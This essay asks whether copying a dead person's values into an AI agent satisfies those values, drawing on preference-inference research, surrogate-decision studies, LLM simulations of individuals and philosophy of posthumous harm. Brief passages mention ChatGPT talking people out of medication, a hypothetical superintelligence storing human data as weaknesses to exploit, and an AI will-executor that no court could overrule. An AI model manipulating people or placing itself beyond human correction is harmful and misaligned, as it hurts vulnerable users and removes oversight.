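# Copying a person's values: does it satisfy the person who held them?

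## What does it mean to copy someone's values into another agent?

Copying a person's values means producing a second instance of what that person wanted, in a form that another agent can consult, act on or come to share. The idea appears in the philosophy of mind uploading (the proposal to move a human mind onto a computer), in research on machines that infer what people want from what they do, and more recently in designs for software that would go on acting for people who have died. Such projects usually focus on whether the copy is good and leave open whether it does anything for the person whose values were copied, especially when that person is dead.

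Suppose a woman called Ada wants the river in her town to be clean, her daughter Mia to be safe, and to finish her novel, which has been stuck at chapter nine for years. In her last months she talks at length to some engineers, who write down what she cares about and how much. After her death they copy this description into another agent, a program that can send letters, hire people and spend money. Ada's first want is about the state of the town and involves nobody in particular, the second is about Mia, and the third is about Ada herself.

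*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on getting AI systems to act on human values and finds that most don't define "value" and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Here, "value" has a narrower meaning, a lasting desire or commitment about how things should be. This includes Ada's desire for a clean river but not her wish for a second cup of tea. The bearer of a value is the person who holds or held it, in this case Ada. A value is satisfied when what it calls for is the case, whether or not anyone feels pleased. If the river runs clean and Ada never hears of it, her value is satisfied even though she gets no pleasure from it. If a friend lies to her on her deathbed and says the river is clean, she gets the pleasure but her value remains unsatisfied.

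Copying is also different from transferring. Copying something creates a second instance and leaves the first unchanged. Transferring it puts the receiver in the giver's place, as when Ada sells her house and the buyer becomes the owner. When people talk about "passing on" their values, they can easily slip from the first meaning to the second.

### Record, executor, adopter

What the engineers have made depends on what the other agent does with the copy. At the least, they have made a record of Ada's values, like a diary or a file on a disk, which nobody has to act on or share. A very capable machine might also hold her values only as a record, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point about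 morality in general. Its example is ChatGPT, which seemed to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication but still talked such people out of taking it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that questions the book's main argument, grants that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. The essay adds that current systems have to learn such concepts very early, from the human writing they train on. That may make it easier to get from understanding a value to being motivated by it, but a system could still understand the value without being motivated by it.

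An executor acts on Ada's values because they are hers, without holding them itself. The term comes from the law of wills, where a solicitor can be a good executor without caring about rivers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to machines. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring which goal a person's behaviour would best serve. A robot that watches a person in the morning will infer that the person wants coffee. If the robot adopts that goal as its own, it will want coffee for itself, which doesn't help the person. The robot should want the person to get what the person wants.

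Their remedy was a two-player game in which the human and the robot share one reward function, the human's. The human knows the function, and the robot has to learn it. In one of their examples, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a person likes paperclips relative to staples, so *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to her. She makes two items of her choice while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Its best policy is to make 90 paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, 90 staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. The choice depends only on the robot's estimate of her preference, not on any preference of its own. Once its turn comes, the robot gets no further evidence about θ. Ada's executor is in roughly the same position after the funeral, apart from whatever turns up in her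 papers.

The first of three design principles in a Scientific American essay is that a powerful machine should exist to realise human values and have no purpose of its own. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) extends this idea to people who have died. It is a speculative design with a working website where people draft an "agentic will" and rehearse it in simulation, though no will ever takes effect. In the imagined future, proof of death would activate an AI agent with the money and memories that the dead person had left to it. The agent would carry out the will indefinitely, and no relative or court could overrule it. The design's principle is that the agent "may become more capable; it may not become someone else," so it could move to newer AI models, but the signed will would stay fixed.

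*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) leans the other way, proposing that AI likenesses of the dead should be "tools of memory, not instruments of influence", with as little power to act as possible. In Ada's case, that means preferring a record to an executor, though perhaps a record that can hold a conversation.

An adopter holds the copied values as its own. It wants the river clean, and would still want that if it forgot Ada had ever existed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how advanced AI might fix values in place for a very long time, lists both goals that are independent of anyone's wishes and goals that are defined by them among those future systems could preserve. Enforcing a ban on certain weapons is an example of the first kind, and always doing what a particular group of humans would have wanted is an example of the second.

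An executor differs from an adopter even if it understands Ada perfectly and is wholly motivated to do as she wished. The two might well behave the same way for years. But suppose a letter turns up in which Ada admits she has changed her mind and would rather keep the jobs at the mill upstream than the trout in the river. The executor has to change course, while the adopter can carry on protecting the river. The adopter poses a different risk, which is that it might lose interest in the river without any letter, because its values are its own to revise.

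### A book given to a library

Copying someone's values into another agent can be compared to donating a book to a library. Suppose Ada gives the town library her only copy of a pamphlet she wrote, which argues that the mill should stop dumping dye. The library now has the text, but it doesn't become Ada or believe what she wrote, any more than it believes the other books on the shelf, several of which contradict her. If she gave the pamphlet so that people would read it, and they do, her wish is fulfilled even though the library never shared it. If the librarian locks the pamphlet in the basement, her wish isn't fulfilled, even though the text survives intact.

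So far the comparison supports a fairly relaxed view of copied values. Something Ada wanted can come about even if whoever holds her values isn't Ada and doesn't agree with her. But the comparison fails in two places.

When Ada gives her pamphlet to the library, she no longer has it, and the library may lend it, sell it or pulp it. Copying her values takes nothing from her. Had the engineers finished ten years early, she would have gone on wanting a clean river just as much as before, alongside an agent that perhaps wanted it too, and no one would have told her that the river was no longer her concern. When the copy starts work the week after she dies, the timing makes it look as though something has passed from her to it, but the procedure is the same and the only difference is that Ada is dead. Whether her death could make the copy take her place is a question about personal identity, which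 the copying doesn't answer. The library comparison obscures this because a donation both transfers the paper and makes the text available to others. A closer comparison would have Ada keep the pamphlet and send the library a photocopy, since values, like the text, can be in two places at once.

The other difference is that a library doesn't act on the contents of its books. Ada's agent can write to the mill, hire a lawyer and pay for a filter. It can also do these things badly, so that the mill's owners become more resistant and the river gets worse. A copy that acts can therefore frustrate her values as well as serve them. A library would need a librarian to have the same effect. A librarian who takes the pamphlet to the town council because Ada left money and instructions for it is an executor. One who reads it, comes to share Ada's view and joins the campaign is an adopter. One who only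 shelves it has kept a record. The library comparison fits record-keeping well but doesn't help much in understanding the executor or the adopter.

Even for records, it matters a good deal where they end up. This was central to an argument on an internet forum about what would be left of humanity after the arrival of a superintelligent machine with no interest in people. One hopeful participant expected a fair amount of human information, including morals, to last in history books and museums. The participant argued that even a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of such a machine, which wants only as many paperclips as possible, would have reason to keep records. An agent has to remember the past to predict the future, and knowing how it came to exist might help it guess what alien rivals would be like.

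Another participant objected to the words "museum" and "library" because both suggest that someone has made the material available to people who might care about it. A paperclip maximiser, they argued, would more likely keep its facts about humans in private memory, as weaknesses to exploit. The hopeful participant replied that a museum could be any place that stores objects of historical interest, and that existing in one might be quite a bit better than not existing.

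Part of this disagreement is about a word, but the objector was right about something that matters for Ada. A confidence trickster with her file would have an excellent copy of her values and would know just what to say to Mia, but would use those values for ends that go against nearly all of them. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, later replied to the museum idea that even a machine with some taste for the interesting would find more interesting uses for the matter and energy that people take up. That counts against keeping living people, or the theme park of recreated creatures that the hopeful participant also had in mind. It is a much weaker objection to keeping a file, which takes almost no matter or energy to store.

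*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay against the notion that people should step aside for cleverer machines, gives a starker example. A book of wonderful theorems in an otherwise empty universe would be a worthless lump of carbon, because a book needs a reader to be precious. That is plausible as a claim about what makes records worth having, but it doesn't carry over directly to whether Ada's values are satisfied. Her wish that people read the pamphlet does require a reader, but clean water would satisfy her wish about the river even if every copy of the pamphlet had burned.

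### Three questions that come apart

Someone who asks whether Ada "lives on" in the agent may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether the content of a person's values survives copying, which is partly an engineering matter. Forethought notes that digital error correction could make mistakes in stored goals extremely unlikely, though it would protect only what the engineers managed to write down.

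Another is whether anything has taken Ada's place. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, whose views on uploading are the subject of Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), pointed out that the novel *Ulysses* stays the same book in many different media, but that this isn't true of its readers. Two people can have the same page in mind at the same moment without becoming one person. Two readers also differ in many other ways, so the example can't rule out that a complete enough copy of Ada would be Ada. But it does show that sharing some content isn't enough to make two people the same person, and a list of someone's values contains much less than a whole mind.

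The third question is whether Ada's own values are satisfied, and the answer doesn't depend on the answers to the other two. Suppose the engineers lose the file, and five years later the town builds a treatment plant to attract tourists. Nothing of Ada's has survived and no one has taken her place, but the river is clean, as she wanted. (Some philosophers would describe this case differently, because they deny that a value can be satisfied after its bearer dies.) Or suppose the copy really is Ada, by whatever standard one likes, but the mill wins in court and the river stays filthy. Ada is then back, but her values are not satisfied.

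While drafting a will, one participant in Hu and Long's project regretted a past wrong and wanted an agent to keep paying people back after their death. They asked, "does that still count as me? Can it change what's waiting for me?" The repayments could reach everyone the participant owed even if the answer to both questions was no.

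## How much of a person's values can be recorded as data?

Two participants in an online discussion about sharing values disagreed about how much a sentence such as "I like mulberries more than blackberries" records. The first said it was already digital information about the speaker's values. People could copy it exactly and use it to predict what the speaker would take from a fruit bowl, without coming to prefer mulberries themselves. The second said the sentence was far from a copy of the preference. With a proper copy and an encyclopedia of berries, someone could predict which berry the speaker would want with chocolate ice cream, as jam on rye bread, or on a cake, and how many pints of one the speaker would swap for a pint of the other. The second participant asked for an example of anyone recording a preference that fully, and the first couldn't give one.

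The first participant was right that once a preference is in a file, it can be copied any number of times without loss. The second was right that the loss comes earlier, when a person puts what they want into words. "I want the river to be clean" doesn't specify how clean, or whether Ada would give up forty jobs at the mill for it or spend money on it that would otherwise go to Mia.

The first participant also thought that we already have plenty of information about what people want and mostly lack the skill to draw inferences from it. That looks more plausible now than it did then, since a current language model already has general knowledge, such as facts about berries, and can infer a good deal from a short file. But the model still needs enough information about Ada to start from, and someone has to be able to tell whether its inferences about her are right.

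### Watching what someone does

Suppose the engineers skip the interviews and instead watch Ada until they can predict what she will do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even this wouldn't be enough to determine her values. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward function. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns those numbers into a policy π, which is a rule for what the person does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner includes all the person's good sense, bad habits and blind spots. An observer sees only π and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

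Say a neighbour hands Ada a petition against the mill, and she signs it. At least three accounts of her fit.

| Account of Ada | Reward for signing | Reward for binning it | How her planner chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a clean river, acts sensibly | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward | Signs |
| Wants a dirty river, acts perversely | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest reward | Signs |
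| Wants nothing, signs by reflex | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards | Signs |

We can't distinguish the first two accounts by observing Ada more. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, because the two minus signs cancel, so both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation Ada could be in. Any other reward function will also fit her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour.

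The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't let us reject the second and third accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two minus signs turn the sensible account into the perverse one, so their programs are almost equally long. The reflex account is about as short as any account can be, since every account that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce what Ada does, and this one contains little else. A realistic account of her would probably be longer, because it would also have to describe how and when she goes wrong, including how much more an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the whole result assumes a programming language that wasn't designed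 to make one answer short. But the argument from the minus signs is hard to answer. If an agent picks one of these accounts and acts on it, the evidence can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the largest possible one.

The observer needs some assumption about what people tend to want or how sensibly they act, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and mostly agree on them, so nobody would suspect Ada of secretly hating the river. The result therefore makes little practical difference for a large part of her life.

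Ada's behaviour doesn't show whether she wants to finish her novel. She has left chapter nine alone for years, perhaps because she wants to finish the book but struggles to get herself to the desk, or perhaps because she has more or less stopped wanting to and is acting accordingly. She told the engineers that she wants to finish it, and believing her is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions. An agent that merely imitated Ada could leave the novel alone, as she did, but one that is supposed to get her what she wanted has to decide whether she wanted to finish it.

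### How well relatives predict

Medical researchers have tested for decades how well one person can predict another's choices. When a patient can't make decisions, most American states direct doctors to a relative or a person the patient chose, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers test these surrogates by giving hypothetical scenarios to patients who can still answer and separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

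*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates' answers matched the patients' 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the default next of kin.

Whether 68% is good depends on how accurately one could predict a patient's choices without knowing the patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule they had built from opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, which were probably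 easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The rule contains no information about any particular patient, and it predicts choices without having values.

A stroke study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how agreement can be high when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In one scenario, patients and surrogates chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and 96% of the 200 pairs agreed. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates said yes equally often, so random answers in those proportions would have agreed about 95% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.18 in this scenario and −0.02 in another.

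Ada's engineers are relying on conversation to improve predictions, but the 2006 review found that it didn't. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found more mixed results. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly, while Moorman's 2009 study of 2,750 pairs found no benefit from such talks.

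Most of this research is about treatments, but Whitlatch's 2009 study, which Clayton and colleagues also include, asked 267 pairs of patients and relatives about values directly. The relatives generally knew which values were important to the patient, but they got the degree of importance right for only 33% of them and significantly underestimated it on 16 of the 24 items. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over. They predicted how their partners would rate the importance of 11 wishes for the end of life, such as avoiding being a burden, on a four-point scale. On average, they predicted the exact rating for 5.1 of the 11 wishes, and whether the partner leaned towards important or unimportant for 8.6. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

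Relatives seem to be decent at listing what someone cares about but much worse at judging how much each thing matters to them. Everyone in town knows that Ada cares about the river, and probably that she'd be sorry about the jobs, so most of the difficulty is in knowing how she weighs one against the other.

Some of the errors may come from relatives who aren't trying to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Other relatives project their own preferences onto the patient, according to studies that Meier and colleagues cite. This can produce a correct prediction when the relative and the patient happen to want the same thing, so a correct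 prediction doesn't necessarily show that the relative knows the patient well.

### Predictors for patients

If a one-line rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as a husband or wife can, a better statistical model might predict them more accurately. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first such predictor to use machine learning, built from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. It predicts whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used demographic data, another used what a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because 63.3% of the sample that Meier and colleagues took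 from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would probably have been right about that often.

These models predict what people like the patient tend to want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* instead proposes a language model adapted to one patient's own data. The paper opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman left in a persistent vegetative state by a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A rule about the general public doesn't help them resolve this, because it gives the same answer for anyone in her condition.

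Critics doubt that a model can predict a person's medical choices from their emails and posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that producing text in someone's style is a different task from predicting what they would choose. It accepts that the method should work when the person's writing contains something relevant, such as remarks about risk or about a religious view of treatment. That seems right, but it means the method depends on what the person happened to write down. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply from the proposal's defenders, quotes another worry, that language models sometimes take incompatible positions when the same question is framed differently. People do this too, which makes the fault hard to test for.

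Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, an older model, predicted treatment choices with about 70% accuracy in a small trial. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and further answers added little. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which used synthetic patients derived from real people's choices, found that the model's predictions agreed with expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, GPT-4 already had a normative assumption that patients choose rationally.

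### Simulating particular people

The largest tests of personal records come from outside medicine. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model one person's material and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. They removed questions that overlapped with the material. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, so that the researchers could measure how often each person's own answers matched.

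A November 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. The last column below shows each score divided by the participants' agreement with themselves.

| Basis for the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
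| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 2024 version became known for a figure of 85%, which was a ratio of the kind in the last column. Guessing the most common answer to every question already scores 75% on that scale. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between those guesses and the person's own consistency the simulation closes. The best simulation closes about two thirds of it. This reflects real knowledge of individuals, since that simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The simulation that had only demographic facts was closer to the generic simulation than to the person.

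The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, but the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 using demographic facts alone and 0.29 using all the data, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If Ada talks warmly about sharing and then keeps the money, she may value sharing but have been weak, or she may value it less than she thinks. This is the same problem as separating the planner from the reward function, and more accurate predictions wouldn't show which explanation is right.

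Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Their accuracy score is one minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The full twins averaged 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

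The full twins had a higher correlation (0.20) than twins given only demographic facts (0.145). Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. Peng and colleagues explain how this difference can arise with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but the full twins show who feels less in control. That is useful to a social scientist but little use to Ada, because her executor needs her answer, not her position among other people.

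The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, although other models up to Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Their new studies also often covered subjects far from those of the 500 questions. Park and colleagues had a newer model and more familiar questions. They estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one item in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. It isn't clear how much the newer model and the more familiar questions each contributed. Still, a late-2026 model with a good record can plainly predict many of someone's opinions on familiar subjects. Ada's executor would often face unfamiliar ones, such as a way of treating dye that was invented after her interviews.

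Simulations also get some people wrong more than others. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave people at the extremes scores close to the middle. The models were old ones, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current systems. But the tendency towards the middle persists. In Park and colleagues' revision, the answers from the best simulation still had only 87% of the spread of the real ones. A simulation of Ada, who wrote a pamphlet about her river, might therefore express milder views about it than she held.

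### Which answers matter

These accuracy scores count every question equally, but Ada cares about some questions much more than others. Suppose a record gets 97 out of 100 questions about her right, far more than people match when they answer the same survey twice, but is wrong about the river, Mia and the novel. An executor using that record would know her opinion of nearly everything and still be of almost no use to her. A record with 80 right answers could serve her better if the 20 wrong ones were about things she hardly cared about. To tell which kind of record they have, the engineers would need to ask Ada what matters most to her and test the record separately on those things, including how she would trade them off against each other.

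They might also ask people who know her. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from merely seeming human, and says the strongest test of fidelity needs a judge who knows that person. Matching questionnaire answers tests only part of that fidelity. Mia could probably notice an out-of-character answer that no survey would detect, though if she is like the relatives in the medical studies, she would also mark some of her mother's real answers as wrong.

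A person's stated preferences can change even while they are being recorded. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), fifteen people taught an AI agent their wishes for medical care by working through five scenarios, and nine of them revised at least one stated preference as they did so. One cut the weights for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after a single scenario. Lifestyle preferences were stable, while goals of care and the trade-offs over pain and cost changed more. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

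Some of this inconsistency comes from carelessness or a bad day, and a longer interview could average it out. In other cases the person may not have made up their mind. The berry lover may not know how much mulberries are worth to them in blackberries until someone offers them a choice. If Ada never weighed the jobs at the mill against the trout, the file can contain at most a guess about what she would have decided.

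## Can a person's values be satisfied after the person has died?

The American painter Clyfford Still spent most of his life trying to get all his art into a single museum or, failing that, to keep it from the public permanently. This was perhaps his strongest desire, and it was fulfilled about thirty years after he died. Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), which argues that events can harm or benefit people who are already dead, begins with this case. Timmerman's review of the book, *David Boonin* (2022), puts the number of works at roughly 2,400.

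Still wanted the works to be together, and they are, so his desire is satisfied. Someone could agree with this but think it came too late to do him any good. Similarly, suppose the agent that holds Ada's copied values gets the mill to install a filter two years after her funeral. The river is then clean, as she wanted. To work out whether this made her life go any better, we need a theory of what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call a theory of well-being.

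A few philosophers would deny that a person's desires can be satisfied after death. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, discusses an early theory of the philosopher Chris Heathwood's, on which a desire is satisfied only if the person still has it when what they want happens. If someone wants fame today but loses interest overnight, becoming famous tomorrow doesn't satisfy the desire. Death ends a person's desires, so on this theory nothing that happens afterward can satisfy them.

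Boonin uses a baseball fan called Chris to argue the other way. In January 2018 Chris has a desire about that year's World Series, and it is frustrated in October when the Red Sox beat the Dodgers. What he wanted to be true was simply false, even though the match that made it false was nine months away. This seems the better account of getting what you want. Ada wanted the river to be clean, whether or not she went on wanting it. But a satisfied desire might still benefit someone only while the person has it, and most of the dispute is about benefit and harm.

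### Desire satisfactionism

Desire satisfactionism is the theory that getting what we want is good in itself for us, and failing to get it is bad in itself for us, apart from any further effects. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know they have become allergic to cherries. Eating the pie is good in itself for this person but bad overall, because it frustrates so many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick.

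Lukas defends the simplest version, which counts every desire, whatever it is about. The value of a life is the total intensity of its satisfied desires minus the total intensity of its frustrated ones. Suppose Ada's desire for a clean river has an intensity of 8, her desire for Mia's safety 10, and her desire to finish the novel 6. She died with the novel unfinished, and Mia is safe. If the river becomes clean, these three desires contribute 8 + 10 − 6 = 12. If it stays filthy, they contribute −8 + 10 − 6 = −4. The difference is 16, twice the intensity of her desire for a clean river, and neither total depends on whether Ada finds out. These numbers only illustrate the theory, since nobody can measure desires this precisely, and the medical studies suggest that even close relatives are poor judges of the rough weights.

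On this theory, Ada benefits from the combination of her wanting the river to be clean and its being clean, not from the clean river alone. Her desire, which is one part of that combination, is a fact about her.

The theory has two main rivals. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain, so it rules out benefit or harm after death if there is no afterlife. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2025) shows how such a theory could allow for harm after death. Suppose the actor Christopher Walken dies this year believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year, and Tarantino doesn't win. If false beliefs are bad for people, Walken's life contains one more bad thing because of an event after his death.

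### Harms that nobody feels

Hedonists accept the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects what they experience. The principle has some appeal. The philosopher Shelly Kagan asked how something could benefit a person without altering the person at all.

One well-known case against it comes from Thomas Nagel, and Kagan later called the case the deceived businessman. In Lukas's telling, the man believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and this makes him happy. But his wife is unfaithful and hates him, his children despise him, and his colleagues ridicule him behind his back. They hide this so well that his experience is just what it would have been if the love and respect were real. Many people nonetheless think his life is going badly for him. A desire satisfactionist can explain why, since he wanted actual love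 and respect and didn't get them. The friend who told Ada on her deathbed that the river was already clean deceived her in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

Robert Nozick's experience machine involves no deceivers. Someone floats in a tank with electrodes in their brain, and the machine gives them any experience they want, such as writing a great novel. Many people judge that a life in the real world would be better for the person than a life in the tank, even if the two felt identical. Some experiments have cast doubt on this judgement by asking people to imagine they are already in the machine and say whether they would leave. According to Timmerman, Boonin pointed out that the questions stipulated that leaving would wipe the person's memory, which is a good reason to stay even for someone who would otherwise prefer the real world.

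In Boonin's example, Bob's partner Carol has agreed to be faithful but is secretly having an affair. Bob never finds out, and the affair doesn't affect his experience in any other way. Boonin compares him with Rob, whose life is the same except that nobody cheats on him. If Rob's life seems better for Rob than Bob's is for Bob, the experience requirement is false.

Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that a victim who doesn't know about a slander might still suffer from its effects, for example by losing friends without knowing why. A dead person can't suffer such effects, so a comparison with the dead needs a living victim who doesn't suffer them either. Bob and the businessman meet that condition, but only by stipulation, because real affairs and real contempt usually show in some way.

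If these cases succeed, the step from the living to the dead looks short. Heathwood sets out the argument like this:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on the person's experience.
2. If so, an event that happens after a person's death can be bad for that person.
3. Therefore an event that happens after a person's death can be bad for that person.

He assumes that what holds for harm also holds for benefit, so the argument would cover Ada's river as well as Still's museum. Boonin reaches the same conclusion by arguing that frustrated desires best explain unfelt harm, and that people can have desires about what happens after they die. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that explanation. In another review, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, Chan (2023) observes that someone could explain Bob's misfortune differently and still accept harm after death, for example by holding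 that an honest relationship is good for people whether or not they want one.

The arguments so far depend on sharing the judgement about Bob or the businessman. Some philosophers instead start from the claim that nothing can harm the dead and conclude that the experience requirement must be true. Timmerman, who admires the book, thinks its argument will mainly persuade people who already lean towards desire satisfactionism.

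### The missing subject

The businessman exists, but once Ada is dead, there is nobody for a dirty river to be bad for. The Greek philosopher Epicurus used this reasoning to argue that death is nothing to us, and it applies equally to events after death, because we no longer exist when they happen. So someone could accept the first premise above and still reject the second.

This problem arises from the existence requirement, the principle that something can be bad in itself for a subject at a time only if the subject exists at that time. The principle still allows an event to harm someone who doesn't exist yet. If a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later, the dumping can harm Jules by causing an illness, which is bad in itself and happens while Jules exists.

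In Heathwood's main example, a man called Zed wants to be cremated and tells people so, but they bury him after he dies. Defenders of posthumous harm have four ways of explaining whom this harms and when.

Most say that the burial harms Zed before he dies, during the years when he wanted cremation. This dates the harm to the period of the desire and respects the existence requirement, since he existed then. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg developed this view in 1984, and Steven Luper and Boonin defend versions of it. The obvious worry is that it makes a burial cause something in the past.

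Pitcher replied that the burial makes something true about the past without causing anything to happen then. If someone blew up the world during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would already have been true during Reagan's term that he was the penultimate president. Hauskeller (2017), who quotes this example in a commentary, thinks Pitcher's account still amounts to backward causation, because on that account the fact that the event is going to happen harms the living person.

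Heathwood thinks the charge fails, and his reply has two steps. First, the people who bury Zed make it true that his earlier desire was frustrated. This is no stranger than a smoker announcing her last cigarette and then lighting another five years later, so that the earlier one wasn't her last. Second, Heathwood applies the general principle that someone who has a frustrated desire at a time is worse off at that time because of it. Neither step requires the burial to cause anything in the past. James Stacey Taylor, a sceptic, grants that making things true about the past is usually unproblematic, but asks for a demonstration that this holds in the case of harm. The two steps seem to provide one, at least for anyone who accepts the general principle. A critic who rejects the principle is objecting to desire satisfactionism, and the same objection would arise for living people.

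Boonin also replies to people who think that harm must obey the laws of physical causation. Carol's affair harms Bob the moment it happens, even if he is on the other side of the world, and no physical influence travels that fast. If this isn't a reason to deny that Bob is harmed, then backward causation shouldn't be a reason to deny that Zed is. Timmerman finds no fault with the comparison but suspects it might be a better argument against the desire theory than for posthumous harm.

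Joan Callahan objected that if the harm happens while Zed is alive, the careless mortician who buries him seems to be to blame years before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answered that blame can wait for the deed even when the harm comes earlier. The timing of the harm is still the odder part. As Luper admits, people typically don't think they have got what they wanted until it happens, and it sounds strange to say that a filter installed this year made Ada better off when she was thirty. The view also has trouble with desires that people give up while still alive, which matters more for a copy that changes its mind.

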